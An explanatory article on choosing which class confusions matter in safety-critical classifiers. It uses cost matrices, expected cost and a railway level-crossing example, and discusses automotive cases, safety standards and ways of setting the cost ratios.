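# Deciding which class confusions matter in safety-relevant classifiers

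## Class confusions, cost matrices and a worked example

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scans that show a tumour and scans that don't, or pedestrians and plastic bags in front of a car. Every practical classifier makes mistakes. A class confusion is a mistake described by the class the input belonged to and the class the classifier gave it. In a safety-relevant classifier, a few confusions can kill someone and most of the others are a nuisance at worst, so its builders have to work out which ones deserve their effort. Cost-sensitive classification is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem. Its basic tool is the cost matrix, a table with a cost for every possible confusion.

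Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, give the example of tumours in medical images. A doctor may care fairly little if the software confuses two malignant types or two benign ones, but classifying a malignant lobular carcinoma as a benign fibroadenoma is a more serious error. The direction of the mistake also matters. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that classifying a malicious program as benign has worse consequences than classifying a benign program as malicious.

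The natural unit is therefore an ordered class pair, written true → predicted. Malignant → benign is a miss (a dangerous case labelled as harmless), while benign → malignant is a false alarm. A classifier with K classes has K(K−1) such pairs, so there are 2 pairs for two classes and 12 for four. The image classifiers that Hartnett and colleagues tested have 1,000 classes, and so 999,000 pairs.

Zhang and Evans credit the approach to two works. In 1999, Pedro Domingos published MetaCost, a procedure that wraps around an existing classifier and makes its output sensitive to costs, without using any knowledge of its internals. His department, UW CSE (2014), later called it perhaps the most widely used algorithm of its kind. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out when a table of costs is reasonable and how to make the best decision with one. The underlying idea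 is older than both works, and Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, cites work on fixed misclassification costs from 1974 and 1984.

### The level crossing

The running example is a camera at a railway level crossing, and all of its figures are invented. When something triggers the camera, a classifier labels the event as person, vehicle, animal or clear. The labels person and vehicle stop the train, animal slows it, and clear lets it pass at full speed.

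Most modern classifiers reach a label in two stages, which Ferrer (2022) distinguishes in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. First, the model produces a score for each class, usually meant as a probability. For one event at the crossing, these might be 2% person, 1% vehicle, 7% animal and 90% clear. Then a decision step turns the scores into a single label. This step usually picks the most probable class, here clear, but it can use other rules, including one that takes the costs into account.

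To find out how the classifier performs, someone runs it on events whose true class people have already established, and counts the results. The table of counts is a confusion matrix. Here it is for 10,000 events at the crossing:

| True class | Predicted person | Predicted vehicle | Predicted animal | Predicted clear | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 380 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 400 |
| Vehicle | 10 | 585 | 3 | 2 | 600 |
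| Animal | 30 | 10 | 900 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Clear | 40 | 20 | 140 | 7,800 | 8,000 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 9,665 correct labels, and the other cells hold the 335 errors. The accuracy is therefore 96.65%.

The table also gives the class priors and confusion rates. The class prior is how often each true class occurs where the system operates. If these 10,000 events are typical of the crossing, the prior for person is 400 in 10,000, or 4%. The confusion rate of a pair is the share of the true class that gets a particular wrong label. The classifier labelled four of the 400 person events as clear, so the confusion rate of person → clear is 1%.

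### Why accuracy is a poor guide here

If the classifier had labelled those four people as vehicles, it would still have made 335 errors, with an accuracy of 96.65%, but the train would have stopped for all four. If the eight people it did label as vehicles had instead been labelled clear, accuracy would again be the same, but the number of people in front of a train at full speed would rise from four to twelve.

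Accuracy is even more misleading for classifiers that ignore the camera. A program that always answers "clear" is right 80% of the time at this crossing, because 80% of events are clear. One that always answers "person" is right 4% of the time. The first is twenty times more accurate, but it never stops a train, even when a person is on the crossing.

One common fix is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct labels over the classes, so that 400 persons count for as much as 8,000 clear events. The crossing classifier gets 95% of persons right, 97.5% of vehicles, 90% of animals and 97.5% of clear events, for a balanced accuracy of 95%. Ferrer shows that this measure makes the cost of an error inversely proportional to how common the true class is. At the crossing, any error on a person would then weigh 20 times as much as any error on a clear event only because clear events are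 20 times as common, and rarity is a poor measure of harm. Balanced accuracy also treats person → vehicle and person → clear the same, since both are errors on persons.

### The cost matrix

A cost matrix replaces these accidental weights with chosen ones. It has the same layout as the confusion matrix, but each cell holds the harm done when that confusion happens once. For the crossing:

| True class | Predicted person | Predicted vehicle | Predicted animal | Predicted clear |
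|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Vehicle | 0 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Animal | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Clear | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary. Elkan notes that costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness rather than money, and that multiplying the whole matrix by a positive constant leaves every optimal decision unchanged. So the ratios are what matter in this table. Sending a train at full speed towards a person costs 1,000 times as much as stopping a train unnecessarily, and any objection to the example should be to that ratio. For a real system, Ferrer advises developers to set the costs together with experts in the task.

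Mistaking a person for a vehicle, or the reverse, has a cost of zero in the matrix because both labels stop the train. For Elkan, making a prediction means acting as if it were true, so two labels that trigger the same action can't differ in harm unless someone also uses the label for something else. If the crossing also sent a report to the police, for example, the zeros would need to be reconsidered. Hartnett and colleagues rule out such zeros by requiring every wrong label to have a cost above zero. Zhang and Evans allow them and, in the simplest version of their method, mark each pair with a 1 if anyone cares about that confusion and a 0 if nobody does.

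Ferrer goes further and uses actions rather than labels as the columns of the cost matrix. Her medical example has two classes, tumour and no tumour, but three possible decisions: operate, send the patient home, or do more tests. The matrix for the crossing could likewise have stop, slow and pass as its columns, but keeping the four labels makes it easier to compare with the confusion matrix cell by cell.

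The layout of cost matrices varies between sources. The tables above have true classes as rows and predicted classes as columns, as do Ferrer's matrices and the output of *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, a function in the standard Python library scikit-learn. Elkan, Turney, and Hartnett and colleagues put the predicted class first. Feeding a matrix of one kind into software that expects the other swaps person → clear with clear → person, and the program will then run without warning, using a cost of 10 for the fatal error and 10,000 for the needless stop.

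### Expected cost

The confusion matrix gives how often each error happens and the cost matrix gives how bad it is. Expected cost combines them into the average harm per event. For true class *i* and predicted class *j*,

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_i \sum_j P_i \, R_{ij} \, c_{ij}$$

where $P_i$ is the class prior, $R_{ij}$ is the confusion rate and $c_{ij}$ is the cost. (On the diagonal $R_{ij}$ is the share of correct labels, which cost nothing here.) Take person → clear. The prior is 0.04, the confusion rate is 0.01 and the cost is 10,000, so this cell contributes

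$$0.04 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 4$$

cost units per event. The counts give the same answer: four errors at 10,000 each make 40,000, spread over 10,000 events. The figure rests on only four observed errors, and a fifth would push it up to 5.

Turney and Ferrer both point out that if every error costs 1 and every correct label costs 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, which is one minus accuracy. So anyone who reports accuracy alone has already chosen a cost matrix that treats all twelve confusions at the crossing as equally bad, and I doubt any railway would accept that.

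Adding up all the cells gives the crossing an expected cost of 6.164 per event. Ferrer proposes comparing this number with the expected cost of the lowest-cost policy that ignores the input and always makes the same decision. At the crossing, that policy is to stop every time. It costs 5 for each of the 1,000 animals and 10 for each of the 8,000 clear events, which comes to 8.5 per event. Dividing 6.164 by 8.5 gives about 0.73, so a classifier with 96.65% accuracy has an expected cost only about 27% lower than stopping at every event. Always answering "clear", which is 80% accurate, costs 702 per event.

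The prior is a separate factor, so it can come from a different source than the confusion rates. Test sets often contain a much larger share of dangerous cases than the real world does, because researchers need enough of them to measure those rates. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), researchers generated 294,000 samples in a simulator and then discarded most of the normal ones. Failures made up about 43% of the 53,088 samples that remained. If the researchers kept every failure, the share before the cut was roughly 8%. For such cases, Ferrer advises measuring the confusion rates on the unaltered test data and putting the real site's priors into the formula. If a second crossing lies next to a school and 8% of its events are persons, the contribution of person → clear there is 8 instead of 4. This holds only if the classifier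 mistakes people for a clear crossing at the same rate in both places, and different light or a different camera angle could easily change that rate.

The formula is standard in statistics textbooks, but Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, finds that machine learning papers rarely use its general form. They tend to use substitutes such as the F-beta score, a measure for two-class problems that combines the share of dangerous cases found with the share of alarms that were right. Ferrer objects that when two systems have the same expected cost, at the costs F-beta implies, F-beta gives the higher score to the one that raises more alarms, whether or not the alarms are correct.

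Practice varies more than that complaint suggests. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image-analysis software, tells developers to check for "unequal severity of class confusions". It recommends measures that include the costs of confusions, such as expected cost, if developers can estimate those costs well enough, and testing each class separately if they can't. The robot navigation researchers report accuracy together with several cost-based figures. One is the share of near-misses and collisions that their classifier catches. Another is the share of the total cost of all failures that it catches, so missing one high-cost failure can outweigh catching several low-cost ones.

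### When one cost per pair is too coarse

A cost matrix simplifies by giving every instance of a confusion the same cost. It treats a person standing on the rails the same as one who has almost left the crossing. Turney suggests splitting such a class in two, as a hospital might replace "sick" with "sick and young" and "sick and elderly" if a wrong diagnosis harms older patients more. He calls this solution imperfect when the cost varies continuously. An alarm ten seconds before the train arrives is worth more than one three seconds before, but there is no natural point between them at which to split the class.

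In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) give each example its own cost instead of using a cost matrix. For online comments, they based the cost on how strongly annotators agreed about whether the comment was toxic, so a mistake on a unanimous case has a higher cost than one on a split vote. One of their models had an error rate of 5.3%, but its errors accounted for only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most of them were on comments that annotators also disagreed about. The gap was smaller for photographs of wild and cultivated plants, where the error rate was 11.7% and the cost share was 10.4%.

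Annotator agreement is a sensible source of costs when the label is a matter of judgement, but it would be a bad one at the level crossing. Annotators might well disagree about a figure in fog, and a mistake about it would then be assigned a low cost, though the person is in as much danger as one in full sun. Kang and Mussmann's framework accepts costs from any source. For a physical hazard, the cost of an individual case would have to come from something like the person's distance from the rails or the speed of the train.

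## Deciding which confusions the application can tolerate

In the level crossing's cost matrix, the person → vehicle and vehicle → person cells could be set to zero without data because the train responds the same way to both classes. The other cells also depend on the train's response, so it makes sense to work through the system's actions before debating whether to assign a mistake 500 or 1,000.

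### From labels to actions

The developers start by listing every action the system can take and which labels trigger it. For each pair of true and predicted classes, they then ask what happens if the system takes the action for the predicted class. Based on the answer, they mark the confusion as tolerable, limited or unacceptable. A tolerable confusion needs no further work, a limited one is acceptable up to a rate the developers set, and an unacceptable one calls for measures in the classifier or around it.

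For the crossing, the marks might look like this:

| True class | Train stops | Train slows | Train passes at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Correct | Unacceptable: the train may still hit the person | Unacceptable: the train hits the person at speed |
| Vehicle | Correct | Unacceptable: the train may still hit the vehicle | Unacceptable: the train hits the vehicle at speed |
| Animal | Limited: longer delay than necessary | Correct | Limited: the train may kill the animal |
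| Clear | Limited: needless stop | Tolerable: short delay | Correct |

These marks sort the classifier's 335 errors into 17 unacceptable, 160 limited and 158 tolerable ones. Only about 5% of the errors put a person or a vehicle in front of a moving train, and nearly half need no attention.

Some of the marks could change at another site. If cattle graze beside a fast line, animal → clear is probably unacceptable, because a cow can derail a train.

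The "what happens" question is easy to answer too quickly, especially for false alarms. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes three prompts that safety engineers use. Omission means the system fails to do something it should, such as stopping for a person. Commission means it does something it shouldn't, such as stopping when nothing is in the way. Incorrect means it does the right sort of thing badly, such as slowing when it needed to stop.

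Their example of commission is a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which can cause a rear-end collision. A needless stop at the crossing could likewise throw standing passengers to the floor, and motorists who have waited too often for no reason may start driving round the barriers. If either happens regularly, the clear → person confusion needs a stricter limit.

### Labels that share an action

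The crossing classifier confused people and vehicles 18 times. If the developers merged the two classes into one called "obstruction", accuracy would rise from 96.65% to 96.83% and every train would behave as before.

In a satellite classifier, a lot can depend on whether two labels call for the same action. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) studies software that monitors a satellite's reaction wheels, the motor-driven discs that turn it to face the right way. The software reports either normal operation or one of four anomalies, which the paper calls A to D for confidentiality. Each anomaly has three urgency levels, so D3 is the most urgent form of D.

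The software labelled 19.2% of true D2 cases as D3 and 14.4% of true D3 cases as D2. Those error rates are poor for a safety system, but it recognised 99.6% of all anomalies as anomalies of some kind. Whether the D errors matter depends on how ground staff respond to the urgency level. If they run the same checks the next morning after every D warning, the errors do no harm. If a D3 warning calls out an engineer at night and a D2 warning goes into a weekly report, about one in seven of the wheels closest to failure could wait a week. Longuet and colleagues explain that a more urgent wheel is more likely to break down soon, so the ground station needs to hear about it faster. That suggests the responses do differ, and that labelling a D3 case as D2 is worse than the reverse.

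In the same test, the software labelled 6.7% of A1 cases as normal. This figure is smaller but may deserve more attention, because presumably nobody responds to a wheel labelled normal, however the ground station handles its warnings. However, A1 is the least urgent form of A, so a later measurement may well reveal the fault in time.

Two labels can also require the same action at first but different actions a moment later. A car has to avoid hitting both pedestrians and cyclists, but Molloy and McDermid point out that it may also use the label to predict where the object will go next. Cyclists move differently from pedestrians, so labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist can make that prediction wrong. They note that the official investigation of a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, identified a wrong prediction of this kind as one of the factors. Developers therefore have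 to trace a label through every part of the system that uses it, including parts that only make estimates, before they decide that a confusion is harmless.

### The Cruise collision

Some labels that select actions don't name objects. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi then hit her too. The confusion that caused further harm came after this second impact. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision, concluded that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked her until it hit her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

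The recall document on the website of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a subsystem that detects collisions and selects the car's response. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is, depending partly on whether the impact was at the front or the side. The subsystem was in effect a small classifier with its own mapping from labels to actions.

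When Cruise released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the incident, it confirmed that the car had classified the impact as a side collision rather than a frontal one. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet (six metres), dragging the woman with it. Exponent found that the car reached 7.7 miles per hour and that most of the woman's body was outside the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light (Carrier Management, 2024). The car could have made an emergency stop where it was, and pulling over would have achieved very little because it was already in the kerb lane.

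The two directions of this confusion have very different consequences. If the system mistakes a side collision for a frontal one, the car stays stopped in traffic, where it blocks the road and someone might run into it. Mistaking a frontal collision for a side one makes the car move when a person may be underneath. Pulling over is normally cautious after a collision, so it is easy to treat as a safe default. The recall covered 950 of Cruise's driving systems because the weakness was in how they chose a response and could have appeared in any of them.

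### Deriving the classes from traffic law

So far the classes have been given, and the only question has been which confusions between them matter. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) ask which classes an automated car needs to tell apart in the first place. They extract everything the German road traffic regulations require a car to do. One rule, for instance, obliges vehicles to let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing, so the car has to recognise pedestrians, crossings and the carriageway.

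Each type of object then has a set of required behaviours. A specific type inherits the behaviours required for the general one, so whatever applies to vehicles also applies to buses. If two types have identical sets, Mori and colleagues merge them, much as person and vehicle could merge at the crossing. This leaves 39 legal categories, including one for objects that no rule mentions. About half are things like locations, which a car can't collide with but which change what it must do.

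They arrange the categories in a tree. Objects with no duties are at the root, and each branch adds duties. When a category could go under several parents, they compare the duties each parent lacks and choose the one whose missing duties carry the heaviest penalty if ignored.

Mori and colleagues next add distinctions based on collision safety, because the law requires drivers not to harm anyone but doesn't rank collisions by severity. They separate pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from people protected by a car body, and obstacles likely to cause injury from those likely to cause only damage. They also set apart children and animals, which can move erratically. This adds only six categories, because the legal duties already reflect many of the same differences.

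The last step is to add categories for perception. A tree and a wall can impose the same duties on a driver, but they look so different that both the people who label training images and the software that learns from them will do better with separate classes. When the duties are the same, confusing a tree with a wall is usually harmless, unlike most confusions between categories from the legal step.

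Mori and colleagues find that the distance between two classes in the tree only partly captures how bad it is to confuse them, though earlier work used such distances. One reason is that severity can depend on the direction of the error. They suggest that mistaking a child for a dog may be more severe than mistaking a dog for a child, because the car may then take less care than it must, while the reverse error makes it take more care than it strictly needs to. A symmetric measure such as tree distance can't express this difference. The tree also mixes legal, safety and perceptual distinctions, and a step of one type isn't comparable with a step of another. Among the legal categories, a greater distance does mean more broken rules, but some rules matter far more than others.

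Mori and colleagues also looked for fallback categories that a car could safely assume when in doubt. They found four candidates but rejected two, because a car that is wrong about being on a motorway or in a built-up area will badly misjudge the permitted speed. They conclude that most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a broken rule and are therefore critical.

That test is strict, since breaking a traffic rule on an empty road harms nobody. A list on which nearly every confusion is critical also gives developers little help deciding where to start. The analysis covers only one country's law, leaves out the different types of traffic signs, and deliberately ignores speed. It works better as a minimum list of classes a car has to distinguish than as a measure of how serious each confusion is.

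### The same confusion in different scenes

A class pair says nothing about where the mistake happens. Japan's eAI project, which develops ways to repair trained models, deals with this by analysing each error together with a scene. 石川, Arcaini and 吉岡, in *自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術* ("AI repair technology for the safety of automated driving"), show two rows from its risk table, which the project drew up with car companies and safety experts:

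| Confusion | Scene | Hazard | Risk level | Error rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pedestrian → motorbike rider | Pedestrian in front of the car | Car doesn't brake and hits the pedestrian | 5 | 4% | Acceptable |
| Motorbike rider → pedestrian | Another vehicle close behind | Car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind | 3 | 35% | Not acceptable |

The more dangerous confusion passes and the less dangerous one fails because the verdict depends on both the risk level and the error rate. A scene belongs in the table because needless braking would be a much smaller problem with no vehicle close behind.

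The 4% still looks high when a mistake could mean hitting a pedestrian. It would be easier to defend if it applied to single images and the car saw the same pedestrian in many images before it had to brake, because a mistake in one image might then have no effect.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build their analysis around such sequences. They define a hazardous misperception pattern as a scenario in which some behaviour of the car would cause a crash, together with a sequence of perception errors that would produce that behaviour. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the dangerous behaviour is to start turning while another vehicle is too close. The car might do so if it misses the oncoming vehicle over several frames, or if it keeps misjudging the vehicle's position and so gets its speed wrong. Missing a distant vehicle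 may be harmless, so a pattern might count only misses within 20 metres.

For each pattern, the chance of a crash is a product:

$$P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{scenario and errors})$$

The developers set a maximum for the total probability of a crash caused by misperception, and Salay and colleagues treat this maximum as a risk budget to divide among the patterns. Allocating more of it to one pattern leaves less for the others. A better classifier reduces the middle factor, while avoiding unprotected left turns reduces the first factor without any change to the classifier.

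Two classifiers with the same error rate per frame can present very different risks, because some errors are more likely to recur in consecutive frames. Salay and colleagues compare errors caused by rain with errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car. They treat the rain errors as independent from one frame to the next, so a long run of them is unlikely. The reflective surface, however, is still there in the next frame, so the same error will probably recur.

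Part of the budget has to allow for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this part on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, which leaves 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on crashes caused by people also apply to automated cars. The Cruise collision casts doubt on that assumption because the car made its worst error after the impact, which a list of pre-crash scenarios does not include.

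They also add a margin for chance to each measured error rate. If *m* is the rate and *N* is the number of test cases, the 99% limit is

$$m + 2.58\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

At the level crossing, the classifier labelled 60 of the 1,000 animals clear. The measured rate is 6% and the upper confidence limit is 7.9%, so a railway that tolerates at most 7% couldn't yet be confident that the classifier complies. For person → clear, with 4 errors in 400, the formula gives a limit of 2.3%, but the approximation is poor with so few errors. An exact calculation gives about 3%, three times the measured rate.

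### Putting numbers on distance and speed

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure how much braking or steering an error would demand. They point out that standard scores give the same penalty for failing to detect a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for failing to detect a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

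For a missed object, their main measure is the hardest braking the car would need at any moment during the miss. If the object keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v \, t)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ is the distance and $t$ is the car's reaction time. Kaul and colleagues set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds. They class a miss as safe below 2 m/s², moderate from 2 to 4, critical from 4 to 6 and imminent above that. Some invented cases show how quickly the class changes:

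| Closing speed | Distance | Braking needed | Class |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 50 m | 1.1 m/s² | Safe |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 50 m | 4.5 m/s² | Critical |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 10 m | 7.1 m/s² | Imminent |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m | 50 m/s² | Imminent, and far beyond what brakes can do |

All four rows describe the same confusion, vehicle → clear. Doubling the speed at 50 metres turns a safe miss into a critical one.

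Phantom objects need a different measure, because a car can lose a lot of speed by braking gently for one. Kaul and colleagues add up the unnecessary braking for as long as the phantom lasts. In one recording, a tracking system reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds. The braking demand was never severe, but it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h. In another recording, a system missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking demand peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² and then fell as both vehicles slowed to a stop.

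Kaul and colleagues tested three perception systems on two public collections of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for criticality. Many of the errors above the thresholds were probably harmless too, because the check for possible collisions ignores lanes and road layout. In nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the test vehicle's path.

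Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors worth a closer look, not to certify that a system is safe. The measures require the true positions of all objects, so a car can't compute them while driving. They also don't account for class, so a missed pedestrian and a missed lorry at the same distance and closing speed get the same score, although the pedestrian is much more likely to die in a collision. Developers therefore still need the distinctions that Mori and colleagues draw between protected and unprotected road users.

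### What the standards require

Three international standards address much of this problem for road vehicles. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates a hazard on three scales, summarised in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure, the probability of the situation, runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm, if at all.

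A table turns the three ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. If every rating is at least 1, adding their numbers gives the same result: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety level. A driverless taxi that overlooks pedestrians in a city might rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D. Needless braking with another vehicle close behind might rate S2, E3 and C2, which gives level A.

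These ratings apply to hazards, and developers still have to work out which class pairs can cause each one. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the method to perception software. One of its safety goals is to detect and classify objects reliably in diverse and unfamiliar driving scenarios. The goal is sensible, but it doesn't specify whether a pedestrian → cyclist confusion is tolerable, or at what rate.

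A misclassification needn't involve a fault in the sense of ISO 26262, because the network can give the wrong answer while the camera and the computer work exactly as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise from the limits of a system that is working normally or from foreseeable misuse. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, warn developers against assuming that a QM rating is sufficient.

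Abbaspour and colleagues consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. They rate this hazard S2 and C2, and it is still classed as QM, but under ISO 21448 the developers must assess the remaining risk. The paper assumes for illustration that this risk is too high, so the example shows how the procedure works and isn't evidence about a real product.

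ISO/PAS 8800 complements the other two standards with guidance on AI in road vehicles. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, it addresses weaknesses such as poor performance on unfamiliar inputs and recommends measures including redundancy and robustness testing.

The standards leave much of the detail to developers. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, found no concrete perception tests in ISO 26262, the forerunner of ISO 21448, or UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products. UL 4600 required developers to report at least the rates of missed and phantom objects and let them choose any further measures. The review predates the full ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but the underlying difficulty remains. ISO 26262 assumes that developers can specify everything a system should do, and nobody can fully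 specify what a pedestrian looks like.

Developers also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that ISO 21448 allows for this, and they can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the camera at the level crossing replaces a human keeper who overlooked one person in 50. The camera labels one person in 100 as clear, so it satisfies the principle that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. Another principle requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The single camera fails that principle if a second camera would halve the misses at a modest price.

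## Setting the cost of each confusion

At the level crossing, the harm from person → clear is rated unacceptable and the harm from clear → person is rated only limited. These ratings rank the two confusions but don't give the railway a number for either cell of the cost matrix. Someone still has to decide whether the first is 50 or 5,000 times as bad as the second, and the answer affects how often trains stop unnecessarily.

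### Levels and ratios

Safety engineers usually grade harm in levels. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in manufacturing and healthcare, they list the ways a system can fail and grade each failure for severity, for probability and for how easily someone could detect it beforehand. Gao, Wen and Machida, in *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, apply this to a classifier for 43 traffic signs. They drop the detection grade because the car acts on each image as it arrives, and they give every one of the 1,806 class pairs a severity level:

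- Level 0 means no danger, as with pedestrian crossing → school crossing.
- Level 1 means a bad effect that is unlikely to cause an accident.
- Level 2 means a possible serious accident, as with speed limit 30 → speed limit 80.

Levels like these are ordinal. A 2 is worse than a 1, but could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Expected cost is the sum of each confusion's harm multiplied by its probability, so it needs ratio costs, where a cost of 10 means ten times the harm of a cost of 1. Gao and colleagues therefore convert their three levels into scores of 0, 1 and 10, choosing the 10 to penalise the dangerous confusions heavily.

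Their results show that the weight of 10 affects which classifier is judged safer. On 6,315 test images, their best single network made 17 level-2 errors and 27 level-1 errors. Averaging the probabilities of three networks gave 14 level-2 errors and 47 level-1 errors. If a level-2 error has a weight of 10 and a level-1 error has a weight of 1, the single network totals 197 and the average totals 187, so averaging is safer. If the level-2 weight is 5, the totals are 112 and 117, so the single network is safer. The order changes at a weight of about 6.7, and the FMEA levels don't determine whether the weight should be above or below that.

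The same problem can change a single decision at the crossing. For the event that the classifier scored as 2% person, 1% vehicle, 7% animal and 90% clear, the crossing's costs give an expected cost of 251.4 for the label clear and 9.35 for the label person, so stopping the train is much the better choice. Replacing the costs with their ranks, from 1 for the mildest confusion (clear → animal) to 8 for the worst (person → clear), keeps the harms in the same order but changes the expected costs to 0.51 for clear and 2.84 for person, so the train passes at full speed.

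Some of the levels in Gao and colleagues' table are also questionable. The table puts give way → priority road at level 0, although a car that makes this mistake will take a right of way that belongs to someone else. It puts stop → priority road at level 1. A few odd entries are hard to avoid in a table of 1,806 cells, so a second person should check it before anyone uses it.

Gao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, a language model, the finished severity table and each network's confusion matrix, and asked it to decide how much each network's vote should count. The combined system made 13 level-2 errors with GPT-4o's weights, against 11 with weights calculated from the severity scores. Its accuracy was slightly higher with GPT-4o's weights, at 98.50% against 98.40%, so it made about six fewer errors overall but two more of the dangerous ones. A difference of two errors is weak evidence against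 using GPT-4o to set the weights, even though Gao and colleagues tried several prompts and reported the best. They did not test whether a language model could fill in the severity table itself.

### A method that uses only levels

*Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers* (Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson) describes a University of York method that follows ISO/IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques. Experts grade how often each class occurs and how bad each confusion would be, both on a five-point scale from very low to very high. Fixed thresholds convert the measured rate of each confusion to a grade on the same scale. One lookup table combines this grade with the grade for how often the class occurs, and a second combines the result with the grade for how bad the confusion would be to give the risk. Any pair of classes whose risk exceeds a chosen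 level needs treatment.

This method is attractive because experts only have to agree on grades. However, the second lookup table has identical columns for high and very high impact, so raising a confusion's grade from high to very high doesn't change the outcome.

*Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* (Alpizar Santana, 2022) gives an example with ten classes of animals and vehicles, treated as things a self-driving car might meet. Of the 21 confusions that need treatment, dog → cat ranks worst, with a risk of 4.72, and truck → car ranks fourth, with 3.7. Both have very high impact, the top level, dog → cat because injuring a dog can have legal consequences in the UK, and truck → car because a car overtaking a truck could misjudge the manoeuvre and crash. Their order therefore depends on their confusion rates, which are 13.24% for dog → cat and 3.91% for truck → car. With ratio costs, truck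 → car would rank above dog → cat if its harm were more than 3.4 times as great, which is surely true of a crash while overtaking. The decimals in the risk scores don't measure harm, because Alpizar Santana added them to guide a search algorithm between levels.

The thresholds can also hide a dangerous pair. Confusion rates up to 2.5% count as low or very low here, including the 1% rate of person → clear at the crossing. If the railway graded the frequency of persons as low or medium, the overall risk would be low at most, even with very high impact, and the railway would not act on it if it treated only risks above medium. Yet this confusion makes up 65% of the crossing's expected cost. Alpizar Santana presents the grades as an illustration and leaves real values to experts in the application. A railway would certainly need much lower thresholds.

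Levels are still useful for a first pass. A panel can't carefully estimate 1,806 ratios, but it can sort the pairs into a few levels and then carefully estimate the ratios between those levels.

### Getting the ratios

Accident records are one source for the cost of a confusion, which depends on how often it ends in an accident and how bad the accident is. For the crossing, suppose a needless stop delays 200 passengers by five minutes each, or 1,000 passenger-minutes in total. Suppose also that one in ten of the people the camera misses is killed, and that each loses 40 years of life, or about 21 million minutes. The average loss per miss is then 2.1 million minutes, equal to 2,100 needless stops, whereas the cost matrix sets this ratio at 1,000.

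These inputs are invented, but a real railway could look most of them up. The one-in-ten figure would be the least certain, because a single crossing has too few accidents to estimate it. The railway would need records from many crossings, or counts of near misses. A hospital could do a similar calculation using treatment data on the years of life patients lose when treatment starts late and the complications that follow needless biopsies.

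Where records are missing, the developers can ask experts how many needless stops they would accept to prevent one train from passing at full speed with a person on the crossing. The answer gives a ratio, whereas asking how bad the confusion is from 1 to 10 would produce levels again. If three experts answer 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the highest answer dominates their mean of 3,700. The median is 1,000, and so is the geometric mean, which suits ratios better.

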